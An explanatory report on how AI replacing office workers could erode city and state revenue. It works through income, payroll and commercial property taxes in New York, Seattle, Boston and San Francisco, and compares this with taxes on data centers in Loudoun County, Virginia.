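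Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, instead ranked metropolitan areas by the share of skills in local job postings that generative AI could substantially change. San Jose again came first, at 59 percent, followed by Seattle, Washington, San Francisco and Austin. New York scored about 49 percent, and the average was 44 percent. The researchers warn that a high score means local work may change, but jobs will not necessarily disappear. The two methods rank places similarly, but this does not make either one a forecast of job losses, particularly since both start from much the same idea of which tasks AI can do.

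Press reports on the Tufts index give confusing figures for lost income. Angelo (2026), in *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*, cited 9.3 million jobs alongside $200 billion in lost income. That works out to about $21,500 a job, which is implausibly low for programmers and analysts. The $200 billion comes from Digital Planet's slow-adoption case.

| Speed of AI adoption | Jobs lost | Yearly income lost | Income per job |
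|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.7 million | $200 billion | $74,000 |
| Median | 9.3 million | $757 billion | $81,000 |
| Fast | 19.5 million | $1.5 trillion | $77,000 |

The median loss is 7.5 percent of national wages and salaries but about 6 percent of jobs, because the jobs at risk pay more than average.

### Why a few taxpayers and employers matter so much

Both rankings count workers, but some workers pay much more tax than others. New York City's Independent Budget Office has estimated in past years that the top 1 percent of filers pay around two-fifths of the city's income tax. Much of their income is bonuses, partnership profits and investment gains, which rise and fall with the markets. That helps explain why a stock market crash does so much damage in the comptroller's forecast. Replacing junior analysts would not change most of those large tax bills, at least until the firms earned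 less.

The same is true of California, which depends even more heavily on its income tax. *CA Credit and the Risk of an AI Bubble*, by the investment firm Breckinridge, compares the state's borrowable cash with its budget. The percentages it gives imply that the budgeted income tax for fiscal 2026 equals about 58 percent of general fund spending.

Seattle's JumpStart tax gets most of its revenue from a small number of companies, of which Amazon is the best known. Its revenue is also sensitive to how much individual employees earn. Under the original rates, the largest employers paid 1.4 percent of the whole pay of staff earning between $150,000 and $400,000, and 2.4 percent for staff earning more. An engineer earning $250,000 brought in $3,500 a year and a manager earning $500,000 brought in $12,000, while an employee earning $149,000 brought in nothing.

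Because of that threshold, AI could reduce the number of junior office jobs in Seattle for years without much effect on JumpStart revenue. Revenue would fall later, because fewer junior hires would mean fewer people advancing to senior jobs. If a large employer cut its senior staff first, or moved them to Bellevue, the city would lose revenue immediately.

Office workers also support other people's jobs. The economist Enrico Moretti, in *Local Multipliers* (2010), estimated that each additional skilled job in an industry that sells beyond the city creates about 2.5 jobs in local services, such as restaurants, clinics and building maintenance. Other researchers have found smaller effects. Moretti studied places that were mostly adding jobs, and losing jobs may not have exactly the opposite effect, since a clinic or a restaurant can survive for a while with fewer customers.

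Losing the service jobs too would reduce city income tax revenue further, but by less than losing the office job. If all 2.5 service workers earned $40,000, each would pay about $1,126 in New York City income tax before credits, so the city would lose another $2,800 if they lost their jobs. That is roughly half the $5,379 it lost on the office worker.

The comptroller's scenarios imply similar ratios. Under Job Replacement, the city is missing about two other jobs for every missing office job at the end of 2030. In the Shockwave, the ratio is only 0.7 because so many of the lost jobs are office jobs. A weaker national economy accounts for some of the missing jobs in both scenarios, so neither ratio measures the multiplier alone.

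### When the worker leaves and the job stays

New York State taxes nonresidents who work from home for a New York office under its convenience-of-the-employer rule, unless the employer needs the work to be done outside the state. Working from home in New Jersey to avoid a commute does not count as such a need. Connecticut and New Jersey have responded with similar rules that apply to residents of states with such a rule.

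New York's convenience-of-the-employer rule protects the state's income tax revenue much better than the city's. If an employee earning $150,000 moves from Queens to New Jersey and works from home for the same employer, the state keeps collecting roughly the same $8,291 in income tax, but the city loses the $5,379 it had been collecting.

New York's rule also doesn't cover work that AI takes over, because it applies only to employees' wages, wherever the employees work. When an employer replaces an employee with a model running in Virginia, New York has no wage to tax.

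### Tax revenue has risen so far

Recent tax collections in New York and California show no sign of erosion. New York City's business tax revenue in June 2026 was 50.9 percent higher than a year earlier, and the total for the year through June was almost $11 billion, up 9.5 percent (Accounting Today's *Wall Street's record profits boost NYC tax revenues* (2026)). Record profits at the largest banks drove the increase. New York State collected $127.5 billion in its last fiscal year, $2.3 billion more than the governor had estimated two months before the total came out (Bloomberg Tax's *New York Collects $2.3 Billion More Than Forecast in February* (2026)). The state comptroller credited the stock market and Wall Street. California's tax collections in fiscal 2026 were ahead of budget when Breckinridge wrote. San Francisco's business tax revenue has also grown because companies based there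 have increased their worldwide sales.

Much of this money comes from the AI boom. Technology firms accounted for 85 percent of the S&P 500's return in 2026 through mid-May, according to Goldman Sachs figures that the New York City Comptroller cites. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed nearly 40 percent of US growth in the first three quarters of 2025 to AI investment. Fitch Ratings' *U.S. States, Locals Face Shifting Headwinds with Strong Resilience* (2025) singles out California and New York for having income tax collections that are sensitive to the markets.

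All of these taxes were collected before AI shares fell in the autumn. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). It was slightly lower on December 4. The decline from the record is about a third of what the comptroller's office assumed in its bust scenario, although that scenario was for the broader market. The effect will reach city and state budgets only after banks pay their year-end bonuses and taxpayers settle their taxes on 2026 gains in the spring. Until then, the rise in revenue is good evidence that AI has not yet eroded these tax bases, but it is a poor guide to next year.

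The gains are also uneven among knowledge cities. New York's metropolitan area gained 30,640 technology workers between 2022 and 2025, while the San Francisco Bay Area lost 23,900, according to counts by the property firm CBRE reported in *New York added 30,640 tech workers in 3 years* (Estrada, 2026). New York has a large banking sector, and across the United States and Canada, finance, insurance and real estate companies added 90,530 technology jobs over the period, while the technology industry itself lost 21,262. The Bay Area still leads in AI specialists, and 26 percent of its technology job postings list AI skills, compared with 17 percent in New York.

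The credit rating agency Moody's concluded in 2026 that AI will widen the gaps between local tax bases. Research on American municipal bonds, reviewed in *Artificial intelligence and local debt* (2026), is consistent with that conclusion. Counties whose employers advertised more AI jobs attracted educated workers, saw property values rise, and paid less to borrow. But those counties are mostly places where companies build or install AI, so the finding doesn't show what happens to a city whose employers mainly buy AI to do work they used to pay people for.

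### Hiring has slowed more than layoffs have risen

As far as anyone can measure, few employers are firing office workers because of AI. The New York City Comptroller reports that a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of about 750 chief financial officers found that AI's effect on total employment through 2026 was below 0.4 percent. Clerical jobs shrank while skilled technical jobs grew. Companies named higher efficiency as their main reason for investing in AI, ahead of cutting labor costs. Angelo reported that by May 2026 the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas had counted about 49,000 layoffs that employers linked to AI since January, compared with 55,000 in all of 2025. Some were at technology companies that wanted to free up cash for AI infrastructure, so a layoff linked to AI does not always mean that a model took over the work.

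Layoffs have stayed low for two years, but so has job creation, and the comptroller's office notes that the two used to move in opposite directions. The slowdown in hiring seems to have hit young graduates in New York City hard. In the year to March 2026, the unemployment rate among people aged 22 to 27 was 7.3 percent for those with a college degree and 7.1 percent for those without, the first time graduates had the higher rate. The office thinks AI may be replacing entry-level tasks, but says nobody can yet connect these trends to AI with certainty. Nationally, job postings are also somewhat lower in the metropolitan areas that Indeed Hiring Lab rates as highly exposed to AI.

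New York companies may use AI more than survey data suggest. The Census Bureau found that about 17 percent of the state's businesses used AI in early April, compared with 20 percent nationally. Yet the state accounts for about 9 percent of American use of Claude and only 6 percent of the country's jobs. A few large employers, many of them in finance, could explain the difference if they use AI intensively. Those employers also pay a large share of the city's taxes.

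Since the pandemic, New York City's job growth has come from lower-paid work. Health care and social assistance added 253,100 jobs, and without them private-sector employment would have fallen, according to state comptroller figures cited in an essay in Vital City, a policy journal. Finance, insurance and information together added 26,000. This pattern began before AI could have had much effect, so it should not count as evidence that AI is replacing workers, but it leaves the city with little growth in the jobs that bring in the most tax.

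### Whether other jobs would restore the revenue

*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues against worrying that AI will erode taxes on wages. ITIF, a Washington research group that opposes heavier taxes on capital, expects most workers whom AI displaces to move into other jobs, as workers did after earlier waves of automation, so that wages keep supporting the tax base.

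In a simple national model from ITIF, labor's share of income would have to fall from 57 percent in 2023 to about 52 percent for tax revenue to drop below its starting level in one year, because economic growth adds to revenue in the meantime. To keep revenue below that level for ten years, labor's share would have to fall to about 21 percent. Over the past 73 years, it has fallen by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year. The model adds no extra tax on the profits that replace lost wages, which in that respect biases it toward finding a revenue loss.

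The share has continued to fall since. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, 2026). This measure is narrower than ITIF's and was only a little above half in 2023, so the labor share has not dropped by seven points. The decline is slow and far short of ITIF's threshold.

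However, ITIF's threshold is a poor test for a city. Salaries, rents and pensions rise every year, so a government is in trouble well before its revenue falls below last year's figure. In the Job Replacement scenario for New York, revenue never declines, so the tax base would be intact by ITIF's standard, but the city collects $5.5 billion less than it would have otherwise.

The other difficulty is that a worker's next job may be in another city. A move from Manhattan to a similar job in Dallas is entirely consistent with ITIF's argument, but New York loses the tax. The next job may also pay less. The table covers a New Yorker who earned $150,000 and, at the original JumpStart rates, a Seattle employee who earned $250,000 at one of the city's largest companies.

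| What the displaced worker does next | Income tax New York City loses each year | Payroll tax Seattle loses each year |
|---|---|---|
| Finds similar pay at another large employer in the city | none | none |
| Takes a $90,000 job in the city | $2,326 | $3,500 |
| Finds similar pay in a suburb but keeps living in the city | none | $3,500 |
| Moves to a suburb but finds similar pay at a large employer in the city | $5,379 | none |

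Both cities lose revenue if the next job pays much less. The federal government would lose nothing on the worker who moved to Dallas, which is one reason federal revenue would fall less than any one city's.

The Vital City essay argues that New York can replace the lost jobs with similar ones by becoming the place where companies adapt AI to law, finance and medicine. Its reasoning is that these fields would still need people with both technical and professional knowledge, because they require licenses and their firms hold data that AI companies cannot get. The argument is plausible, and New York's gain in technology workers supports it. But the new jobs would have to pay well to replace the lost tax revenue, because at the city's current rates it takes nearly five people earning $40,000 to pay as much income tax as one person earning $150,000.

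## Office buildings and the commercial property tax

When an office job disappears, New York City stops collecting income tax on it almost at once. The property tax on the worker's office space takes years to fall, and in some cities other property owners make up the difference. In the earlier example of one $150,000 job, that property tax accounted for $3,000 of the $9,729 the city lost.

### How assessors value an office building

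Assessors usually value a house by looking at what similar houses sold for. Office buildings differ more from one another and sell less often, so assessors mostly work from the income a building earns. Brosy, Auxier and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of Commercial Real Estate and City Budgets*, give the standard formula:

Value = net operating income ÷ capitalization rate

Net operating income is a building's rent and other income minus its operating costs, excluding mortgage interest and depreciation. The capitalization rate is the yearly return buyers expect from the building. At a rate of 5 percent, a building with a net operating income of $2.5 million a year is worth $50 million.

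When New York City values an office building by its income, it leaves property tax out of the expenses and adds the tax rate to the capitalization rate. For the median trophy tower in Midtown, the NYC Department of Finance's *FY' 2024 Guidelines for Properties Valued Based on the Income Approach* (2023) list income of $93.42 per square foot, expenses of $37.22, a capitalization rate of 7.49 percent and an effective tax rate of 4.791 percent. Dividing the net income of $56.20 by the combined rate of 12.281 percent gives a value of about $458 per square foot.

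Suppose a tower of one million square feet has these figures and loses tenants who provide 20 percent of its income. The example keeps expenses the same because the owner still has to insure the building, staff the lobby and run the elevators.

| Per year, except value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $93.4 million | $74.7 million |
| Expenses | $37.2 million | $37.2 million |
| Net operating income | $56.2 million | $37.5 million |
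| Value for tax | $457.6 million | $305.5 million |
| Property tax | $21.9 million | $14.6 million |

Losing 20 percent of the income cuts the building's value by 33 percent and its tax by the same share, or $7.3 million a year. If the owner could cut expenses by 20 percent too, the value would fall by only 20 percent. For most buildings, the drop would probably be between 20 and 33 percent.

Buyers may also demand a higher return from a building with empty floors. If the capitalization rate in the example rose to 9 percent, the value would be 41 percent lower than at the start. However, the city chooses the rate it uses for tax and need not follow the market. Market rates for offices rose from about 4.5 to 9 percent between 2019 and 2023, according to *Work From Home and the Office Real Estate Apocalypse* (Gupta, Mittal and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2024). A city that used 9 percent throughout would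 not have counted the fall in value caused by that rise, and owners would be paying twice as much tax relative to what their buildings could sell for. New York kept its commercial capitalization rates unchanged for fiscal 2027, according to the NYC Department of Finance's *FY 2027 RPIE 2024 Income and Expense Distributions* (2026).

### Why the tax falls years after the tenants leave

Office leases often run for ten or fifteen years, and a tenant owes the rent whether or not anyone comes to work. Of the American office space under lease at the end of 2019, 44 percent came up for renewal in the next four years, and in New York about a third did. Attendance at New York offices dropped to 10 percent of its earlier level in March 2020 and had recovered to about half by July 2024. Yet lease revenue across the country was only 15 percent lower at the end of 2023, after inflation. A company that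 replaces a fifth of its staff with AI in 2027 may likewise keep paying rent on the space they used into the 2030s.

Property assessment adds a further delay. New York City based tax bills that start in July 2026 on the income that buildings earned in calendar 2024 and owners reported in 2025, according to the NYC Department of Finance's *Department of Finance Publishes Fiscal Year 2027 Tentative Property Tax Assessment Roll* (2026). A tenant who left in January 2025 would therefore not affect the tax bill until July 2027. The delay can be longer elsewhere, as in North Carolina, which lets its counties go eight years between assessments.

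New York also phases in changes in the assessed value of commercial property over five years. The city taxes whichever is lower, the full new assessment or the phased-in one, according to the NYC Department of Finance's *Utility Property Tax Guide*, which sets out the rule for all commercial property. An increase therefore takes five years to reach the bill in full, but a decrease can count immediately. If the tower in the example had a stable value beforehand, its owner would get the whole 33 percent cut on the first bill that used the new income. GlobeSt's *No Sign of Distress in NYC's Annual Tax Assessments* (2024) counts the phase-in among the rules that protect the city when values drop, but taxing the lower assessment weakens that protection.

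The phase-in helps the city mainly because increases from earlier years continue to raise assessed values. This probably explains why the assessed value of New York's offices rose 4.2 percent for fiscal 2027 while their market value rose only 2.9 percent.

Owners can speed up the loss by appealing their assessments. In New York they apply to the Tax Commission, an independent city agency, by early March, before the city makes assessments final in May. The best evidence is often the sale of a similar building at a low price. Such sales have been scarce because many lenders would rather extend a loan than seize a half-empty tower, and without a sale, owners and lenders don't have to acknowledge that a building has lost value. As more owners fail to refinance, more buildings will sell at low prices, and other owners can cite those sales in their appeals.

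### Who pays when office values fall

The tax revenue a city loses depends on state law as much as on the office market. For example, a city might tax $50 billion of property at 2 percent, and the offices that make up $15 billion of that might lose a third of their taxable value.

| | Tax rate | Offices pay | Everyone else pays | City collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 2.00% | $300 million | $700 million | $1 billion |
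| City sets the total and adjusts the rate | 2.22% | $222 million | $778 million | $1 billion |
| State law fixes the rate | 2.00% | $200 million | $700 million | $900 million |

Boston's property tax works much like the second row of the table. Massachusetts lets a city raise its levy, the total it collects in property tax, by 2.5 percent a year, plus revenue from new buildings. Boston routinely takes the full increase and sets its rates to match. When the city reassessed for fiscal 2025, its existing commercial buildings had lost value. Mayor Michelle Wu wanted to charge commercial owners a higher rate, but Boston was already at the limit on how far that rate may exceed the one for homes, and state lawmakers refused to raise the limit. Taxes on single-family homes rose by more than 10 percent, The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in a 2026 study of five cities.

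New York also sets a levy and divides it among four classes of property: small homes, other housing, utilities and commercial buildings. The city adjusts each class's share every year as market values change and owners build or demolish (Rosenberg & Estis' *New York City Property Tax Levy and Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025)). Commercial property is 22 percent of the city's market value but pays 38.5 percent of a $36.9 billion levy, according to Vital City's *Four classes, four sets of rules*. Offices are about 43 percent of the commercial base. If their tax bills fell by a third, the city would lose about $2 billion, and other owners would have to pay about 7 percent more to replace it. The city's legal limit on the levy might allow that, but the mayor's proposal for a 9.5 percent increase failed in the spring.

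Texas cities need voters' approval to raise the levy by more than 3.5 percent a year. Under this rule, Dallas can still raise its rate to keep revenue level when offices lose value, but it can't collect much more when property values boom, which makes it harder to build up reserves.

California fixes the general property tax rate at 1 percent, so cities cannot raise it to make up for lost revenue. But they may lose less to begin with, because under Proposition 13 a building's taxable value starts at its purchase price and can rise by no more than 2 percent a year until the building is sold. Brosy and colleagues give the example of a San Francisco building that was worth $1 million in 1990 and grew in value by 4 percent a year. By 2020 it would be worth $3.2 million, but its taxable value would be at most $1.8 million. Its market value could then drop by more than 40 percent without affecting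 the tax.

A tower that changed hands in 2019 has almost no such margin between its assessed value and its market value. If it lost a third of its value, the owner could appeal and get a lower assessment until the market recovered, and a sale at the new price would make the cut permanent. San Francisco's losses therefore depend on which buildings lose value. If the 1990 building sold for two-thirds of its peak value, about $2.1 million, the city would collect more tax from it than before.

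### What remote work did to city budgets

Remote work emptied offices faster than AI has, so it offers the best evidence of how empty offices affect a city. In 2022, Gupta and colleagues described what became known as the "urban doom loop," in which falling office values reduce property tax revenue, the city cuts services or raises taxes, people and companies leave, and office values fall again.

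Gupta and colleagues used lease records from 105 American office markets. Lease revenue had dropped 15.28 percent by the end of 2023, although only 44.47 percent of the old leases had expired. If the remaining tenants cut back as much when their leases expired, the total drop would be 15.28 ÷ 44.47, or about 34 percent. The full model also accounts for fixed costs and for uncertainty about how long the market will take to adjust, which they inferred from the share prices of companies that own New York offices. In that model, New York's offices are worth 46.5 percent less in 2030 than in 2019 on average, and 66.6 percent less if the market is still adjusting by then. The estimated long-run decline was 39 percent in the 2022 version of the paper and 46 percent in the *American Economic Review* version (2026), which also estimates a national loss of $556.8 billion.

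Gupta and colleagues estimate that such a decline would eventually cost New York about 4.2 percent of its tax revenue. That estimate appears to include losses on some shops and other commercial buildings. By their count, commercial property tax makes up 12.4 percent of the city's tax revenue. Offices account for about 43 percent of the commercial base, so a 46.5 percent fall in the tax on offices alone would cost the city about 2.5 percent of its tax revenue.

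Brosy and colleagues at the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, asked how much this would matter elsewhere. In their sample of 47 cities, the median city got 10 percent of its general revenue from commercial property tax between 2013 and 2022, and Boston got 33 percent. For 13 cities with large office markets, they combined these shares with earlier estimates from Gupta and colleagues to project the shortfall in 2031 in two ways. The first compares revenue with what it would have been if commercial values had kept growing as before. The second estimates how much revenue a city would need from other sources if commercial property no longer supplied its usual share.

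| Shortfall in 2031, as a share of city revenue | Compared with past growth | Compared with usual share |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 13 cities | 2.6% to 3.5% | 0.9% to 3.2% |
| New York | 3.0% to 3.4% | 2.5% to 2.9% |
| San Francisco | 3.0% to 5.0% | Small surplus to about 2% |
| Boston | 7.1% to 11.9% | 0.3% to about 5% |

Each range reflects uncertainty about how much of a city's commercial property is offices. Boston's results differ so much because its commercial values grew unusually fast before 2022. Assuming that growth would continue sets a high baseline, and a city that had planned its spending around it would face the full shortfall.

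The Pew researchers interviewed officials, business groups and local experts in five cities that looked vulnerable. None had fallen into a doom loop.

| City | Office vacancy, mid-2025 | Commercial property tax, share of revenue | Budget trouble | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 24.3% | 19.8% | Deficit partway through fiscal 2025 | Police overtime |
| Boston | 24.1% | 28.3% | Sharp tax increases for homeowners | Falling commercial values |
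| Dallas | 21.5% | 23.0% | Closed a library and three pools | Rising costs, state limits on the levy |
| Denver | 19.5% | 8.4% | $200 million gap, 169 layoffs | Growth in spending, weak sales tax |
| Milwaukee | 20.2% | 10.4% | Warned of insolvency in 2023 | Pension costs, years of reduced state aid |

The office market was the main cause of the fiscal crisis only in Boston. Milwaukee had the worst crisis, although it suffered least from remote work. In Denver, the damage came partly through shops and restaurants, because the city gets 56 percent of its general revenue from sales tax and only 12 percent from property tax. By 2024, only half of the workers in Denver's older business district had returned.

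Falling office values hurt budgets less than one might expect, because offices are only part of commercial property, which provides only part of property tax revenue. Home values also rose. Atlanta expected to collect $389 million in property tax in fiscal 2026, up from $281 million three years earlier, even though more than 30 percent of its downtown office space was empty.

Budget officials have reason to sound confident because investors in the city's bonds are listening. Leaders of downtown business groups were gloomier. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist who helped develop the doom loop idea, told Columbia Business School in 2026 that office owners were defaulting on mortgages every day, and called it "a slow-moving train wreck." In Boston, two research groups estimated that commercial values could be 35 to 45 percent lower in fiscal 2029 than in fiscal 2024, after inflation, and that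 the city would lose about $1.7 billion over those years if it did not raise tax rates.

Both views fit the evidence so far. Office values have fallen about as much as Gupta and colleagues predicted, and much of the loss is not yet reflected in tax bills. But for most cities the likely cost is a few percent of revenue, spread over a decade. That is a problem for a city that already has a deficit, but it is too small to cause a collapse on its own.

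Converting empty offices into housing may bring people back downtown, but it does not restore the lost property tax revenue. Boston taxes homes at a lower rate than offices, and its conversion incentive cuts the tax on a converted building by up to 75 percent for 29 years.

### Manhattan's recovery and leasing by AI companies

Companies signed new leases for nearly 31 million square feet of Manhattan offices in 2025, 32.3 percent more than in 2024, and leasing sped up again in early 2026, according to the New York City Comptroller. Bank of America renewed and expanded at One Bryant Park, and American Express committed to a new tower at the World Trade Center. AI and technology companies took space at One Madison and One World Trade Center, and the comptroller's office expected Anthropic to lease 330 Hudson Street.

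The comptroller's figures do not separate AI companies from other companies, and banks and law firms account for much of the demand. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Commercial Property Values Show Year-Over-Year Gains* (2026) attributes the gains to banks, technology companies and law firms moving into trophy offices. The gains are concentrated in those buildings. Excluding new construction, the value of Manhattan's trophy offices rose 3.92 percent for fiscal 2027, compared with 2.02 percent for offices citywide (Rosenberg & Estis' *NYC Property Tax Assessed Values for 2026-27*). Among all Manhattan offices that reported to the city, the median building's income grew by 1 percent in 2024, and income fell by 6 percent or more at a quarter of the buildings. According to Commercial Observer's *New NYC Assessment Roll Means Higher Taxes Are On the Way*, some owners face higher taxes on weaker buildings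 because the city is reluctant to lower valuations.

These assessments use income from 2024, so the strong leasing of 2025 has hardly affected the tax base. It will start to affect bills from July 2027, or later where landlords gave tenants months of free rent. City budget officers can therefore expect some growth from offices over the next few years even if AI begins to reduce hiring now.

San Francisco has more AI companies than anywhere else, but its office market is still weak. The share of its office space under lease fell from 95 percent at the end of 2019 to 65 percent by mid-2024. Rents on new leases fell by 35 percent after inflation between 2019 and 2023, compared with 11 percent in New York. Vacancy was still above 30 percent in 2026, so AI companies would have to lease much more space to bring the market back to its 2019 level. The city's revenue from its tax on building sales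 is expected to double, which suggests that buyers have returned, though some of them are probably buying at a discount.

### Fewer workers, or less space for each

An employer's need for office space is its number of workers times the space each one uses. Remote work mostly reduced the space per worker. According to Gupta and colleagues, employers that expected staff in the office four or five days a week increased their space by 1 percent between 2019 and 2023. Those that expected two or three days cut it by 9 percent, and those that expected one day or none cut it by 41 percent.

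AI would mainly reduce the number of workers. A firm with 1,000 employees and 150 square feet for each leases 150,000 square feet. If it replaces 200 employees with AI, it needs 120,000. If it also cuts the space per person by 10 percent, it needs 108,000, or 28 percent less than before.

AI could raise or lower office space per worker. People who supervise AI agents may be able to work from home. But a firm with fewer junior staff at crowded desks may have a larger share of senior people in private offices, and it might spend part of its savings on a better building. AI companies' leases show that they want their engineers together, but these companies are growing, so they are a poor guide to a law firm or insurer that uses AI to manage with fewer people.

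For the city, remote work and replacement by AI differ mainly in what happens to the worker. The table shows what the city loses each year in the earlier example of the New Yorker who earned $150,000, before counting any tax it collects on the employer's AI spending or profit.

| City tax lost | Works from home in Queens | Moves to New Jersey and works from home | Loses the job to AI and finds no other |
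|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | none | $5,379 | $5,379 |
| Sales tax | little | $1,350 | $1,350 |
| Property tax, eventually | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | about $3,000 | $9,729 | $9,729 |

A city loses as much when a remote worker moves away as when AI replaces a worker. But most remote workers did not move far, and those who left still earned a salary that some government could tax, whereas a replaced worker has no salary to tax.

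Cities that tax commuters or payrolls fared worse under remote work. Philadelphia's wage tax revenue from nonresidents fell substantially. Gupta and colleagues report that San Francisco, which bases part of its business tax on where employees work, missed out on about $500 million. These cities would lose revenue in a similar way if data centers replaced knowledge workers, but the workers would also have less to spend.

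AI may therefore be riskier for city budgets than the experience of remote work suggests. Cities coped with a weak office market partly because residents kept their incomes and home values rose. In the 47 cities that Brosy and colleagues studied, the taxable value of homes grew by a median of 24 percent between 2019 and 2022. If AI took the jobs of many well-paid residents, they could not pay as much for housing, and a levy system like Boston's would shift taxes onto homeowners who had just lost income.

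In the comptroller's severe scenario for AI, New York has 145,000 fewer office jobs at the end of 2030 than in the baseline. At 150 square feet per worker, those jobs would fill about 22 million square feet, roughly 70 percent of what companies leased in Manhattan in 2025. At $20 of property tax per square foot, the tax on that space is about $435 million a year. If landlords had to lower other tenants' rents to fill the empty space, assessments across the market would fall and the loss would be larger.

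That loss would come on top of the $4.5 billion that the city would lose from its other taxes in fiscal 2030 under the scenario. Much of the property tax loss would come later, as leases expired in the 2030s, when the city might already have spent its reserves replacing lost income tax.

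## What data centers pay to the places that host them

Loudoun County, Virginia, expects about $1.2 billion in taxes from data centers in 2026 and has 53 million square feet of them, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. That is about $23 a year per square foot, slightly more than the $22 in taxes on the median trophy tower in Midtown Manhattan. But the tower has room for one worker per 150 square feet, while a data center employs about one per 5,000.

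### What a county can tax

Loudoun County taxes a data center's land and building at the same rate as homes, $0.805 per $100 of assessed value. Buddy Rizer, the county's economic development director, puts the average assessed value at $858 per square foot for a data center and $182 for a local office building (Rizer 2025, in *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land*). At those figures, a 250,000-square-foot data center owes about $1.7 million a year on its land and building.

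Loudoun County taxes servers as business equipment, at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, about five times the rate on buildings. More than a dozen states, including New York, Ohio and Pennsylvania, do not tax business equipment, so local governments there collect property tax only on a data center's land and building.

Some places also collect fees on the electricity data centers use. Hermiston, a small city in eastern Oregon, expects about $1.7 million in electricity franchise fees from Amazon in 2026–27, according to the City of Hermiston's *Greater Hermiston Enterprise Zone*. This revenue depends on how much power a site uses, so it does not shrink as the servers age.

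Data center wages add little to local tax revenue. A typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors such as electricians and guards, and they earn about $100,000 on average (*Data Centers in Virginia*, 2024, by JLARC, the state legislature's audit agency). Loudoun County has no wage tax, so it gains revenue from these workers only through their homes, cars and shopping. Construction employs about 1,500 people at its peak, but a building takes only 12 to 18 months to finish.

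The small staff also keeps the county's costs down, because it adds few children to the schools and little traffic. Local officials told JLARC that data centers cost them much less in services than factories or warehouses do.

### How servers lose and regain taxable value

The earlier example of one replaced worker assumed that an average of 30 percent of the servers' original cost was taxable. The table shows one five-year schedule with that average, for $100 million of servers at Loudoun's rate. The county counts 50 percent of the original cost as taxable in the first year and 10 percentage points less each year after that, down to 10 percent in the fifth.

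| Year | Share of cost taxed | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $2.08 million |
| 2 | 40% | $1.66 million |
| 3 | 30% | $1.25 million |
| 4 | 20% | $0.83 million |
| 5 | 10% | $0.42 million |
| 6, if the owner buys new servers at the same price | 50% | $2.08 million |
| 6, if the owner keeps the old ones | 10% | $0.42 million |

An owner who replaces a fifth of the servers every year pays a steady $1.25 million a year. Loudoun has many owners and buildings of different ages, so its revenue should be fairly smooth as long as they keep buying servers. The revenue of a county with one new campus is closer to the pattern in the table.

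The Texas Spur's *Dickens County taxpayers to see 20% cut* describes how Dickens County, Texas, which is thinly populated and has a tax base of about $500 million, is preparing for this problem. Suppose a county of that size raises $5 million a year and a data center adds $500 million of property. The county can halve its tax rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If the new property then loses half its value, the rate has to rise by a third to bring in the same $5 million.

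Revenue also depends on how long owners keep their servers. Five years is still the rule of thumb, but more companies are keeping them longer (Virginia Department of Taxation, *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report*, 2026). On the schedule above, replacing servers every seven years would lower the average tax by 19 percent.

Counties set their own rates and schedules, and some have cut them deeply to attract the industry. JLARC calculated that $150 million of equipment would yield between $0.4 million and $10.8 million in tax revenue over five years, depending on where in Virginia it was located.

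### Loudoun County's revenue

Loudoun's first data center opened nearly 30 years ago. The estimates below come from different sources and do not all count the same taxes, but the growth is far too large for those differences to explain.

| Year | Revenue | Source and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2018 | $195 million | Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend*; tax on computer equipment only |
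| Early 2023 | Over $500 million | WTOP's *Prince William data center revenue hits $100M mark* (2023); projection |
| 2024 | $733 million | *How do data centers benefit the state's economy*; property taxes |
| Fiscal 2025 | About $895 million | WTOP's *Prince William County's data center tax revenue jumps nearly 70%*; estimate |
| 2026 | $1.2 billion | SWVA Today; estimate |
| Fiscal 2027 | Nearly $1.3 billion | The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026); budget |

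The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia research group, attributes the whole $1.3 billion to equipment. That is probably a mistake, since *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) gives the same figure for all data center taxes. The buildings and land, worth $41 billion at the start of 2025, would alone yield about $330 million in taxes.

Data centers supplied 31 percent of Loudoun's local revenue in fiscal 2023, according to JLARC. They supplied 38 percent of the general fund in the proposed fiscal 2026 budget (Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*) and about 40 percent in fiscal 2027. Rizer says the money helped build 32 schools.

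Homeowners have gained too, though by less than the usual estimate. The property tax rate fell from $1.285 per $100 in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 in fiscal 2026. Rizer calculates that this cut saves the owner of an average home assessed at $735,800 about $3,531 a year. But counties also lower their rates when homes become more valuable, and the taxable value of Loudoun's homes has risen every year since 2022. The average homeowner's bill fell by only $57 in 2025, to $6,280. In 2026 it was due to rise by about $141, but the county offset the increase by cutting the tax on vehicles (Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget*).

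A better measure of homeowners' gain is what they would pay without the data centers. Each cent on the property tax rate raised about $17.3 million in fiscal 2026. To replace a tenth of its data center revenue, the county would have to raise the rate by about 7 cents, adding roughly $500 a year to the tax bill on that average home.

### How Loudoun plans for a fall

Loudoun County's forecasts have been both too low and too high. In fiscal 2018, the equipment tax brought in $40 million more than budgeted. By 2023, projections for 2024 to 2026 were nearly $500 million lower than those made two years earlier, according to the *Finance Work Group Report on County Budget* (2023) by the Loudoun Coalition, a local civic group.

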